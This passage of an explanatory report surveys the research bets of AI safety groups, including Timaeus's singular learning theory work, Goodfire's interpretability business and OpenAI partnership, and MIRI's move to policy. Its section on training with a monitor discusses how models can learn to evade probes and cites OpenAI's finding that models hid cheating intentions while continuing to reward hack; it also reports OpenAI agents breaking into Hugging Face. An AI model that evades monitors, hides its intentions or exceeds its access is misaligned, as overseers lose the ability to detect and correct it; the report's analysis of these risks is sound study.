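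Patterning runs the measurement in reverse. Researchers choose a change they want inside the model, use the susceptibilities to calculate which training examples to weight up or down, and train again. Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit, a set of attention heads that detect when a word has appeared before and predict whatever followed it last time. They used the same 3-million-parameter design as the 2024 study and trained four models at each of four settings. Ignoring the text most closely tied to the circuit almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Counting that text four times made the circuit form sooner, often with three induction heads where ordinary training gave one or two. The researchers had selected this text by measuring the model's response to it, though it isn't surprising that a model fails to learn a pattern when the best examples are removed.

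In the harder test, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested, but left out every string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could get a perfect score on the remaining strings with either of two algorithms: checking the nesting or just counting each type of bracket. Only its answers on the omitted strings would show which algorithm it had learned.

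The researchers measured susceptibilities in 30 existing models and designed two kinds of extra training strings, one to make nesting more complex in SLT's sense and the other to make counting more complex. They then trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With strings meant to make nesting costlier | 0.004 |
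| With strings meant to make counting costlier | 0.497 |

All 100 models in the middle row learned to count. The results in the last row also shifted in the intended direction, but not for the predicted reason. The new strings were supposed to raise the learning coefficient of counting. Instead they lowered it for both algorithms, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for their calculation, which is exact only for tiny changes. SLT can still explain the result afterward by the larger drop for nesting, but a developer who wanted to control a model's values would need to know beforehand which way the coefficients would move.

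### Larger models

In early 2024, soon after it started, Timaeus wrote that its main uncertainties were whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities at sufficient scale and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. A year later, it said that it had extended the techniques to models with billions of parameters and that this had eliminated its main concerns about tractability. A few hundred samples often gave consistent estimates even for large models. Timaeus planned to reach tens of billions of parameters during 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions.

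Published measurements don't seem to cover any model larger than the 9-billion-parameter one in Ji and colleagues' review of the literature. That model is a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used it for the first application of patterning outside small models and synthetic tasks.

| Parameters | What researchers did |
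|---|---|
| 3 million | Found stages of learning, strengthened and suppressed the induction circuit |
| 14 million | Compared susceptibilities with features from sparse autoencoders |
| 1 billion | Compared geometry with a circuit found by other means |
| Up to 6.9 billion | Estimated learning coefficients and susceptibilities |
| 9 billion | Measured susceptibilities and reweighted the training data |
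| 27 billion | Retrained with weights calculated on the 9-billion model |

Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and elaborately formatted answers. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by reweighting 74,508 pairs of answers, each labelled to show which was better. About 5 per cent of the pairs got a negative weight, so the researchers swapped their labels. They aimed to improve accuracy on hard comparisons, where the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted, at the expense of accuracy on easy ones, where the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

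Accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent, averaged over five training runs, but accuracy on easy ones fell by almost as much, and the overall score hardly changed. The best published result from SteerRM, a rival method that uses sparse autoencoders, was a gain of 13.2 points on a different model. Weighting pairs by length alone did far worse than patterning. The calculated weights also reduced the bias when reused to train related models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly worked on a model from another family.

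These results are useful, but the researchers measured the improvement on the same benchmark they had used to set the target. Scores fell by 1.4 points on a different benchmark, which they had consulted when choosing their settings. The theory also did not specify how strong the intervention should be, so they searched for a strength that worked.

The intervention also cut the reward model's accuracy from 96 to 52 per cent on easy comparisons about requests that a model should answer. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed the diagnosis by ablation. They then used a more detailed target, which raised the overall score by 1.7 points but gained less on hard comparisons and lost 4.3 points on the other benchmark. Being able to trace a failure to particular examples is an advantage over methods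 that don't allow this. But if correcting a bias toward long answers can damage a model's judgement about refusals, correcting its deeper aims would presumably be riskier.

Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the measurements on Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. They used interventions to identify the components that the model uses to match brackets. They then measured the geometry of all 144 of the model's components at 154 points in training, to see whether the data most tightly constrained the components that mattered most.

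They found a moderate correlation (median 0.51) between changes in ordinary curvature and changes in a component's causal importance, but mostly because both followed a trend across the whole model. A quantity closer to the learning coefficient was more specific to each component. It tracked changes in causal importance across the components as a group, but did not reflect the continued growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

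Their criticism of the standard estimator is more worrying for Timaeus. At this scale, the estimator's samples change each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. The estimate may therefore describe a region where the model no longer does what researchers are trying to explain. If the samples are restricted enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflects only the sampling assumptions. Timaeus had checked its estimator against exact values where those were known, and had found that its estimates for large models were consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

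Ji and colleagues also ask what SLT adds to curvature, a much older measure. In the one-weight example, w² has curvature at its minimum and w⁴ has none, so the theories differ in how they treat terms like w⁴. In Pythia-1B, the contribution of such terms came from a sampler straying outside the region where predictions hold. This result covers only one task in one model, but it suggests that researchers who find a learning coefficient informative should check whether curvature would have given them the same information.

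### New uses and new bets

In its founding announcement, Timaeus said it expected to broaden its research agenda over time. In February 2025, it said it had diversified its research so that it would be useful over a range of timelines. It had begun two projects with the UK AI Security Institute. In one, it was studying whether a model's good test results came from memorization or real generalization, and in the other, how far someone who stole a model's weights could compress them. It was also planning work on jailbreaks, circuit discovery and the choice of training data.

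These are new uses of SLT, and any one of them could fail without the others failing. But none is a new bet, because none would make sense to someone who thought SLT had nothing to offer. Timaeus's news page lists twelve papers for 2025, all of which seem to develop or apply the theory. In January 2026, Timaeus was still hiring people to work on "applications of singular learning theory to alignment". By the test of shared assumptions, it was still a single-agenda organization.

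Having several uses for its theory made Timaeus flexible. When donors only partly funded a proposal on the grants site Manifund, Timaeus skipped to the proposal's last project, on memorization and generalization. Switching was presumably easy because the researchers kept their mathematics and much of their software. Timaeus expected to finish the project by the end of March 2025, but no title on its news page up to January 2026 mentions it. A paper on compression did appear in October 2025.

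If the theory turned out to be a poor guide to real training because gradient descent doesn't behave enough like a Bayesian learner, influence functions would probably still work. They use a general result in Bayesian statistics that relates a change in an example's weight to the way losses vary together, and researchers can check its predictions by retraining. The improvement in the reward model would stand too, although developers would have to compare patterning with SteerRM and other methods on cost and performance alone. Work on compression might remain valid because it concerns the weights a model already has, regardless of how training produced them. The learning coefficient could still help detect stages, provided it did better than curvature.

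The explanation of why models abandon ridge regression would lose its basis, and so would the method of choosing between bracket algorithms by changing their complexity. Timaeus's larger goal of predicting from the data what a model will learn would suffer most. Timaeus would be left with practical tools for interpretability and data selection, which other groups already make without SLT.

Unreliable sampling could do even more damage. Learning coefficients, influence functions and susceptibilities all depend on samples from around the trained weights, so a flaw in the sampling could affect nearly all of Timaeus's work at once. Its applications therefore shared risks from their methods as well as their theory.

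Timaeus did not have a clear rule for when to stop pursuing its agenda. In the discussion of the founding announcement, one of its researchers said the agenda could fail if a few large phase transitions were easy to see without SLT, while those that mattered for alignment were too small to study with reasonable resources. The researcher did not say how much searching it would take to tell whether this was the case.

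The merger broadened the research agenda beyond SLT. Resolution, first called Sequent, brought Timaeus's leaders together with researchers from the UK institute's alignment team, under the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden were on the founding team. Resolution lists five research areas it may pursue: learning theory, with SLT as one approach; scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems that may surpass them); heuristic arguments of the kind ARC studies; game theory; and the study of models' personas. Its leaders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. They plan to give each research director considerable freedom and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

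By September 2026, Resolution also had a team for agent foundations, the search for new theory about how minds work. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names five members and describes a programme that doesn't depend on SLT, which makes it a separate bet. He expects it to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon. In that case, it may well fail along with other slow theoretical work.

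Resolution can afford far more than Timaeus could. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the head of Coefficient Giving calling the award its largest grant for technical AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the total into $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is 64 times Timaeus's 2025 budget, though it covers the whole organization for more than a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August that Resolution was approaching 30 staff. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, so all of its bets depend on the same donor.

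## Goodfire: a company built on interpretability

Goodfire raised $150 million from investors in February 2026, almost as much as Resolution would later get from its only donor. The round valued the San Francisco company at $1.25 billion, less than two years after its founding. B Capital led the round, and Salesforce's venture fund and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, took part. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns.

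Goodfire's announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, also states the company's bet. Developers mostly shape a model from outside, by choosing training data and watching measures of error, and they often don't know why it changes. Goodfire believes that models have intricate internal structure, and that people can learn enough about it to debug a model, monitor it in use and eventually design how it behaves. It hopes this control will extend to situations that nobody can reproduce in a test, a difficulty that also motivates ARC. ARC wants explanations that can replace sampling, whereas Goodfire can use any partial explanation that helps someone fix a model.

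Almost all of Goodfire's work depends on this bet, so it is a single-agenda organization by the test of shared assumptions. But the bet covers a whole field, and Goodfire has already moved beyond its first method.

### From features to neurons

Goodfire began with sparse autoencoders. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network trained to convert each list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and then accurately reconstruct the original from it. If this works, each entry in the longer list corresponds to one recognizable feature. Researchers can then steer the model by turning a feature up or down and feeding the altered activations back in.

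In September 2024, Goodfire described a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3-8B, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model. Its researchers tried several datasets and got the best features for chat applications from a collection of chatbot conversations. They used software to label each feature. They also developed a way to find which features affected an answer, and changed answers by adjusting features with little loss of performance. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025), the company said it was developing a platform called Ember that would give customers direct access to a model's internals.

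In a podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire said that simple classifiers called probes, run on raw activations, sometimes beat sparse-autoencoder features at detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), harmful intent and personal information. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. One likely reason for the difference is that an autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly and may lose information the classifier needs. The Japanese internet company Rakuten uses Goodfire's methods to find personal information in text before it reaches outside providers.

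To use a probe, someone has to decide what to look for and collect labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders were meant to provide an inventory of a model's concepts, which might include some nobody had thought to look for. Rakuten doesn't need that inventory to catch leaked phone numbers, but a developer worried about an unfamiliar kind of deception loses a good deal without it.

Goodfire also came to doubt that each concept has a single direction in a model's activations. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with chief technology officer Dan Balsam and chief scientist Tom McGrath, McGrath emphasizes a shift towards studying the geometric shapes that concepts form. Goodfire launched a series of posts on this "neural geometry" in May 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes a vision model that represents a rabbit in a few dimensions,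 with the ears in one place and the face in another. When a wolf walks in a video, the activations that represent it move with it, which suggests that the model tracks the wolf's parts and their positions.

Another of Goodfire's methods, SPD, starts from the weights. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) says that SPD identifies components that may have contributed to a response and removes them one at a time. If removing a component doesn't change the output, researchers can conclude that it wasn't involved.

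Balsam expects researchers to use different tools for different parts of a model, with geometric methods for the main channel that carries information between layers and weight decomposition for attention. He considers the remaining layers, which contain most of the individual neurons, fairly tractable already.

Goodfire kept much of its tooling through these changes. Autoencoders, probes and geometric methods all start from recorded activations, and by February 2026 the company could collect them from a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire developed automatic labelling for features, and its later work on neurons includes a similar method. Its researchers still try to change a model's behaviour by intervening on its internals, whichever parts they consider important.

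Goodfire's explanation of why neural networks are hard to interpret has held up less well. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, discusses "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". Superposition is the idea that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together. In October 2026, a Goodfire researcher argued that superposition had never been the main problem.

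### "Neural Networks are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI before joining Goodfire, published an essay on 15 October that reinterprets some of the evidence that had persuaded him and the field to believe in superposition. The Hindustan Times describes a well-known neuron in an image-recognition model that responds both to foxes' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken this as a sign that the model packs unrelated features together arbitrarily. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

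He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings related to those it already has. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from the essay, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Another neuron seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali, until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words beginning with "pr".

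If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need a second network to untangle them. Three figures have circulated as a measure of progress.

| Model and date | What Cammarata examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | Interpreted 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | About 90% have one main job |

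The first two rows measure different things in the same model. In 2023 Cammarata reported how many neurons he could interpret with the tools of the time. In 2026, with much better AI tools, he judged how many had a single main meaning, allowing for related offshoots. How generous the judges were about what counts as one meaning matters more than the size of the sample, since chance would move a figure of 70 per cent in 500 neurons by only about 4 points either way. "Pointed shapes" is a single idea, but so is "things found in a house", and a broad enough description will fit almost anything.

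The third row uses a different model and a different unit. A pole is presumably one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, so a neuron can have two. If each pole independently had a 90 per cent chance of having one main job, both poles would have one in only 81 per cent of neurons, and the two jobs might still be unrelated. Qwen3-32B is also much newer and larger than GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata thinks bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognize. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable, though he considers the essay a solid contribution.

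Cammarata estimates that another 7 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs and that he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In a model with a million poles, that 2 to 4 per cent would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles, and the dangerous mechanisms could be among them.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, says researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times example, the neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons and far more combinations of three or more, so nobody could check them one at a time.

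Cammarata's partial answer is to compare a network to a crossword, in which each solved clue limits the possible answers to its neighbours. It might therefore be easier to map the whole network and then measure deception than to look for deception among neurons that nobody understands. He raises the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls it highly speculative.

Goodfire followed the essay with a second post on neurons, summarized in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a model increased its loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons fired in one context and for one reason. Automatically written descriptions of neurons also predicted when the neurons would fire, which is a better test than whether the descriptions sound convincing.

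The critic objects that all this depends on which texts Goodfire used. Interpretability matters for safety mainly because models may do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. An explanation that works on ordinary documents may fail on jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and the critic would like to see tests on each. The same objection applies to the small rise in loss because it is an average. The discarded activations could be unimportant for nearly all text but essential to some rare behaviour.

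Reactions split roughly by specialty. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that the day of the essay's release might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. According to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was merely fine. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and promises details in a companion paper. Until other groups repeat his audits with their own texts and judges, the percentages are best read as one informed researcher's estimates.

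### Paying customers

Investors expect Goodfire to sell something before anyone knows whether interpretability can make advanced AI safe. Goodfire offers its platform for improving models and extracting scientific knowledge from them. It works closely with a limited number of partners, and names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the biology research organization Arc Institute among them.

Goodfire's scientific work starts from the idea that a model trained on biological data may have learned something biologists don't know. McGrath had helped show that people can learn from a model in this way, by extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program, and teaching them to a grandmaster. Goodfire then examined a model that Prima Mente, a health-care company, had built to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA. SiliconANGLE reports that the researchers found the model relied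 mainly on fragment length, which existing literature had not linked to diagnosis. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. The finding does not show how well fragment length would work as a test in new patients.

If interpretability only partly succeeds, scientific discovery protects Goodfire's business more than it protects the safety agenda. Both uses depend on understanding a model's internals, but safety requires a more complete understanding. A biologist can benefit from a single good clue and check it in a laboratory, even if 95 per cent of the model is unexplained. Someone who wants to certify that a model has no hidden aims needs a nearly complete account of it before the model is powerful enough to do damage.

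Goodfire could therefore succeed as a business even if its bet on interpretability for safety failed. If by 2030 its tools reliably found bugs and biomarkers but still couldn't detect a model that conceals its intentions, customers would keep paying and investors would have little reason to complain. A nonprofit whose donors cared only about detecting concealed intentions would be under much more pressure to change its approach.

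Goodfire does not seem to have published a stopping rule. The need for revenue works as a crude substitute, because a company that can't sell its methods will eventually run out of money, however attached its researchers are to them. It also rewards switching methods quickly, because a customer who wants fewer hallucinations doesn't care whether the improvement comes from a probe or an autoencoder. Customers are less helpful judges of safety, because they can see whether a product works for them today but not how a future model would behave once nobody could correct it.

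The essay on neurons may be commercially awkward for Goodfire. If a network's own neurons are the right units to study, a developer with capable AI assistants could do more of the work without specialized tools. Goodfire would still have its software, its experience and some of the best-known people in the field, but part of its early technology would be less necessary. Goodfire let Cammarata publish the argument, which is some evidence that selling a product has not stopped its researchers from criticizing the ideas behind it.

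### Training a model with its own monitor

Goodfire uses the term "intentional design" for applying interpretability during training. McGrath argues in his February 2026 essay for Goodfire that training is usually an open-loop system, like a heater that runs for a fixed time regardless of room temperature. Developers choose the data and the objective, let training run, and check the result later. He wants closed-loop control, in which developers keep measuring what the model is learning and adjust training accordingly.

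In its first demonstration, Goodfire used a probe that detects hallucinations to steer the model as it answered. The probe also supplied a reward for further training by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. The company reports that hallucinations fell by half.

Many safety researchers distrust this kind of training. A probe is useful as a check because the model has not learned to satisfy it. Once training rewards a low reading, the model can get the reward by hallucinating less or by hallucinating in a way that the probe misses. Gradient descent will use whichever change is easier to find. *Don't Fight Backprop* raises this worry in connection with OpenAI's work on "obfuscated reward hacking", in which models were penalized when their written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The models learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

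Suppose a model hallucinates in 100 of every 1,000 answers and a probe catches 90 of them. After the model is trained against the probe, the probe catches 45 per 1,000 answers. The model may now hallucinate in only 50 answers, with the probe still catching nine in ten, or it may still hallucinate in 100, with the probe missing more than half. The probe's count is the same in both cases, so only a separate check, such as having people look up the facts, can distinguish them.

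According to a third-party summary of a Cognitive Revolution interview, Goodfire replies with an experimental result and a principle. In the experiment, when the detectors stayed frozen during training, models learned to hallucinate less without learning to evade detection. The principle is that developers should not fight backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change. If developers block an unwanted update, training still rewards the model for finding a way around the block. Goodfire would prefer to reshape the objective so that the easiest way to improve is the one developers want.

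How much freezing helps depends on what is frozen. If only the probe's weights are frozen, training can still change the model's activations until the probe misreads them. If the probe reads a separate, frozen copy of the model, training can't change how that copy processes text. Training could then get past the probe only by leading the model to write text that the copy misclassifies, which seems harder, though far from impossible under heavy training.

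Hallucination is also a favourable case for the experiment because people can often check facts, so they could notice if the probe stopped working and abandon the method. With deception, the probe may be the best evidence anyone has, so a model that learned to evade it could look exactly like one that had become honest. The success with hallucinations shows that training on a probe doesn't always spoil it, but developers can't infer from it when the method would be safe to use on a model's aims.

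A developer could reduce the risk by using some interpretability tools only for testing, never in training. This might work for a while, but if developers keep revising a model until it passes those tests, they are selecting for models that pass, and the tests gradually lose their value. Tools that share a weakness would also fail together, even if training had used only one of them. Having several unrelated ways to look inside a model would reduce this problem, so Goodfire's range of methods has a safety rationale as well as a commercial one.

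### An offer from OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer as OpenAI staff tried to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. A companion article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

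According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of the reporting, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or finding another form of commercial cooperation. The price would have been over four times the February valuation. The companies did not reach a deal, and Goodfire's managers thought staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. This account of the talks relies on unnamed sources.

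The companies have themselves confirmed a smaller arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside groups that will work with OpenAI's internal models. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to monitor training runs, investigate unwanted behaviour and improve alignment.

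OpenAI presented the programme as a way to get independent scrutiny, and Goodfire's part fits that description least well. According to wording quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work proceeds. Apollo, by contrast, has promised two public reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, but is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

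Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says Goodfire's assessment is the most vaguely described of the four, because the promise of "deep access" doesn't specify what the researchers may see. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

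The agreement also raises the practical question of training against a monitor. If OpenAI retrains a model until Goodfire's tools stop detecting a problem, a clean result will be weaker evidence than it would have been before the retraining. Goodfire would be judging a result it had helped produce, for a customer that had considered buying the company. Goodfire's existing ties to the industry included a $1 million investment in 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

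### Whether a sale is a way out

Shareholders can sell a company, but nobody owns shares in a nonprofit, so it can't pay its backers for having taken a risk. A buyer could have rewarded Goodfire's investors and employees handsomely. OpenAI has enough other research to give its staff new work if interpretability disappointed, though they would have to learn another subject. A nonprofit can merge into a larger organization, as Timaeus did, and developers can hire its researchers without acquiring the organization.

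However, a sale offers limited insurance against a failed bet. OpenAI was interested when it badly needed to understand its own models and Goodfire's research looked promising. If interpretability as a whole turned out not to work, buyers would also find out, and the price would probably fall to what the staff and software were worth for other purposes. An owner would have to sell before the failure was clear, when the managers were most likely to believe in the bet and refuse.

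A sale looks more useful if Goodfire's methods fail only partially. They might remain good for debugging even if they never became reliable enough to certify a model as safe, and a developer might pay for that. Investors would recover their money and researchers would keep their jobs. But the tools would belong to one of the companies whose models most need outside inspection, and other developers might lose access to them. By refusing to sell, Goodfire has remained available to several developers for now, although its managers' reported reason was that independence might be more profitable.

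## MIRI and Redwood Research: what happened when the first bet disappointed

MIRI and Redwood Research each gave up a main research programme and carried on without selling or merging. MIRI abandoned research directions it began in 2017 and turned to persuading governments to halt development of the most advanced AI. Redwood dropped two agendas in about two years and now works mainly on control, the safe use of AI systems that may be working against people.

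### Two agendas at MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong. According to the history MIRI published in January 2024, it shifted its focus around 2003 to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. It then spent several years mostly building communities interested in rationality and in threats to human survival. Research on what it calls agent foundations became its main work in 2013.

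Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical. A program that plays Go is separate from the board it reasons about, but an AI system acting in the real world would be a small part of the world it reasons about. It would have to reason about itself, and its parts might work against each other. MIRI wanted formal descriptions of reasoning under these conditions. One of its results, logical induction, concerns how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved.

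Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the aim of such work in *2018 Update* (2018) as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI did not expect the results to tell anyone directly how to build a safe system. Soares gave infinity as an example. At ten, he couldn't make sense of the fact that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By 20 he could, because later mathematicians had worked out the right concepts and passed them on. He thought that ideas such as "optimization" were still confused in this way, and that developers would need better ones to aim a very powerful system at anything.

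The agenda therefore assumed that safety required concepts nobody had yet, and that a small group could find them before someone built dangerous AI.

In 2017 MIRI added a second set of research directions. It had said in 2015 that it would like to run several research programmes at once when it could afford a larger team, and it presented the new work as a step towards that. The most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent that would be transparent from the start. Researchers wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions. Soares warned that the resulting algorithms would not be able to classify images any time soon.

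MIRI expected this work to be easier to staff. Previously, it had only known how to speed up its research by adding an unusual kind of mathematician, but it now believed that good engineers could contribute too. It aimed to hire about ten research staff in two years. By late 2019 it had hired eight, with a ninth on the way, for a total of 20.

Soares openly acknowledged that the two agendas were similar, so pursuing both provided less diversification than it might appear to. He told prospective recruits that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably also be unexcited by the new work. Both agendas assumed that deconfusion was necessary and that there was enough time to achieve it. Both would fail if machine learning progressed too fast for theory to keep up.

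MIRI also decided to keep new results private by default, so outsiders could not judge whether Soares was right when he wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

### A programme that "largely failed"

In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but said it was disappointed with the concrete results. It was still hiring, and it asked donors for $1 million to grow further.

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Twenty-five months earlier, he had written that nobody expected it to end soon. He didn't know whether the researchers had executed it badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because the project was slow. Soares thought the field was working to a deadline and that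 a slow project was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed.

Some staff left because their skills suited the old work better than anything MIRI was likely to do next. Others tried to rescue the 2017 research directions, and a third group began new experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the decision more mildly, as scaling back while looking for new approaches.

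The announcement did not cause a financial crisis. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million. MIRI chose not to hold a winter fundraiser, saying it would make its case to donors when its plans were more solid.

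MIRI continued its work on agent foundations and other projects. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Evan Hubinger had compared 11 proposals for building safe AI with ordinary machine learning, which was much closer to what other groups were doing.

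MIRI considered supporting a more diverse set of approaches, which would have made it a multi-agenda organization. It could also commit to one new approach or continue some of the old ideas in another form. Its leaders were quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals from elsewhere, so they had little reason to take on several of them. They spent 2021 and 2022 searching for a better plan, supporting the older research on a smaller scale, and debating with others in the field.

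### From alignment research to policy

In 2023 MIRI shifted its priority from technical research to policy, with communications in support. Its main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments at least to build the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) records that Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, became chief executive at the time of the change.

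Two changes of opinion led to this decision. MIRI's leaders had lost more hope in technical solutions, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. They had also gained some hope in politics, because policymakers and the public had reacted to warnings of extinction more reasonably than MIRI's leaders had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. In the US Senate, the majority leader opened a forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

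MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than any other plan that it knew of. At least one staff member disagreed with the choice, and MIRI published the dissent alongside the strategy. The dissenter thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run, and that regulators and AI companies needed technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. Someone outside MIRI asked whether people it had hired for technical ability and optimism about alignment could do policy work at all.

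At the end of June 2024, the agent foundations team left MIRI. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team but no longer expected its kind of research to produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, but rejected both options. When Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers, published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that August, he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no new funding. The decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications then took up more.

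In the discussion of MIRI's announcement, one reader found it hard to reconcile ending support for agent foundations research with campaigning for a halt. The reader argued that a halt is useful only if someone uses the extra time, so MIRI might be expected to keep paying for the research that would need it. A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would be valuable during a halt. The staff member thought agent foundations research was worth having, but said MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves.

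Another participant had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. They concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own direction than staying in an organization that had no hope for their work. The participant was helping to arrange a legal and financial host for the team, which had not yet agreed on a leader or an agenda.

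Agent foundations research has continued on a small scale without MIRI. Garrabrant and others planned to continue as independent researchers. Kosoy's small learning-theoretic agenda was still active in 2025, and Resolution has its own agent foundations team.

By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) described an extinction-level catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. MIRI had dropped plans for a fundraiser that year because it already had just over two years of reserves. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI also announced a 2025 fundraiser in a banner on its website, apparently its first since 2019. If the 2024 strategy still holds in 2026, MIRI is mainly a policy and communications organization with a technical governance team and a little alignment research, and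 it is again close to having a single bet, this time on an international agreement.

### Redwood's injury classifier

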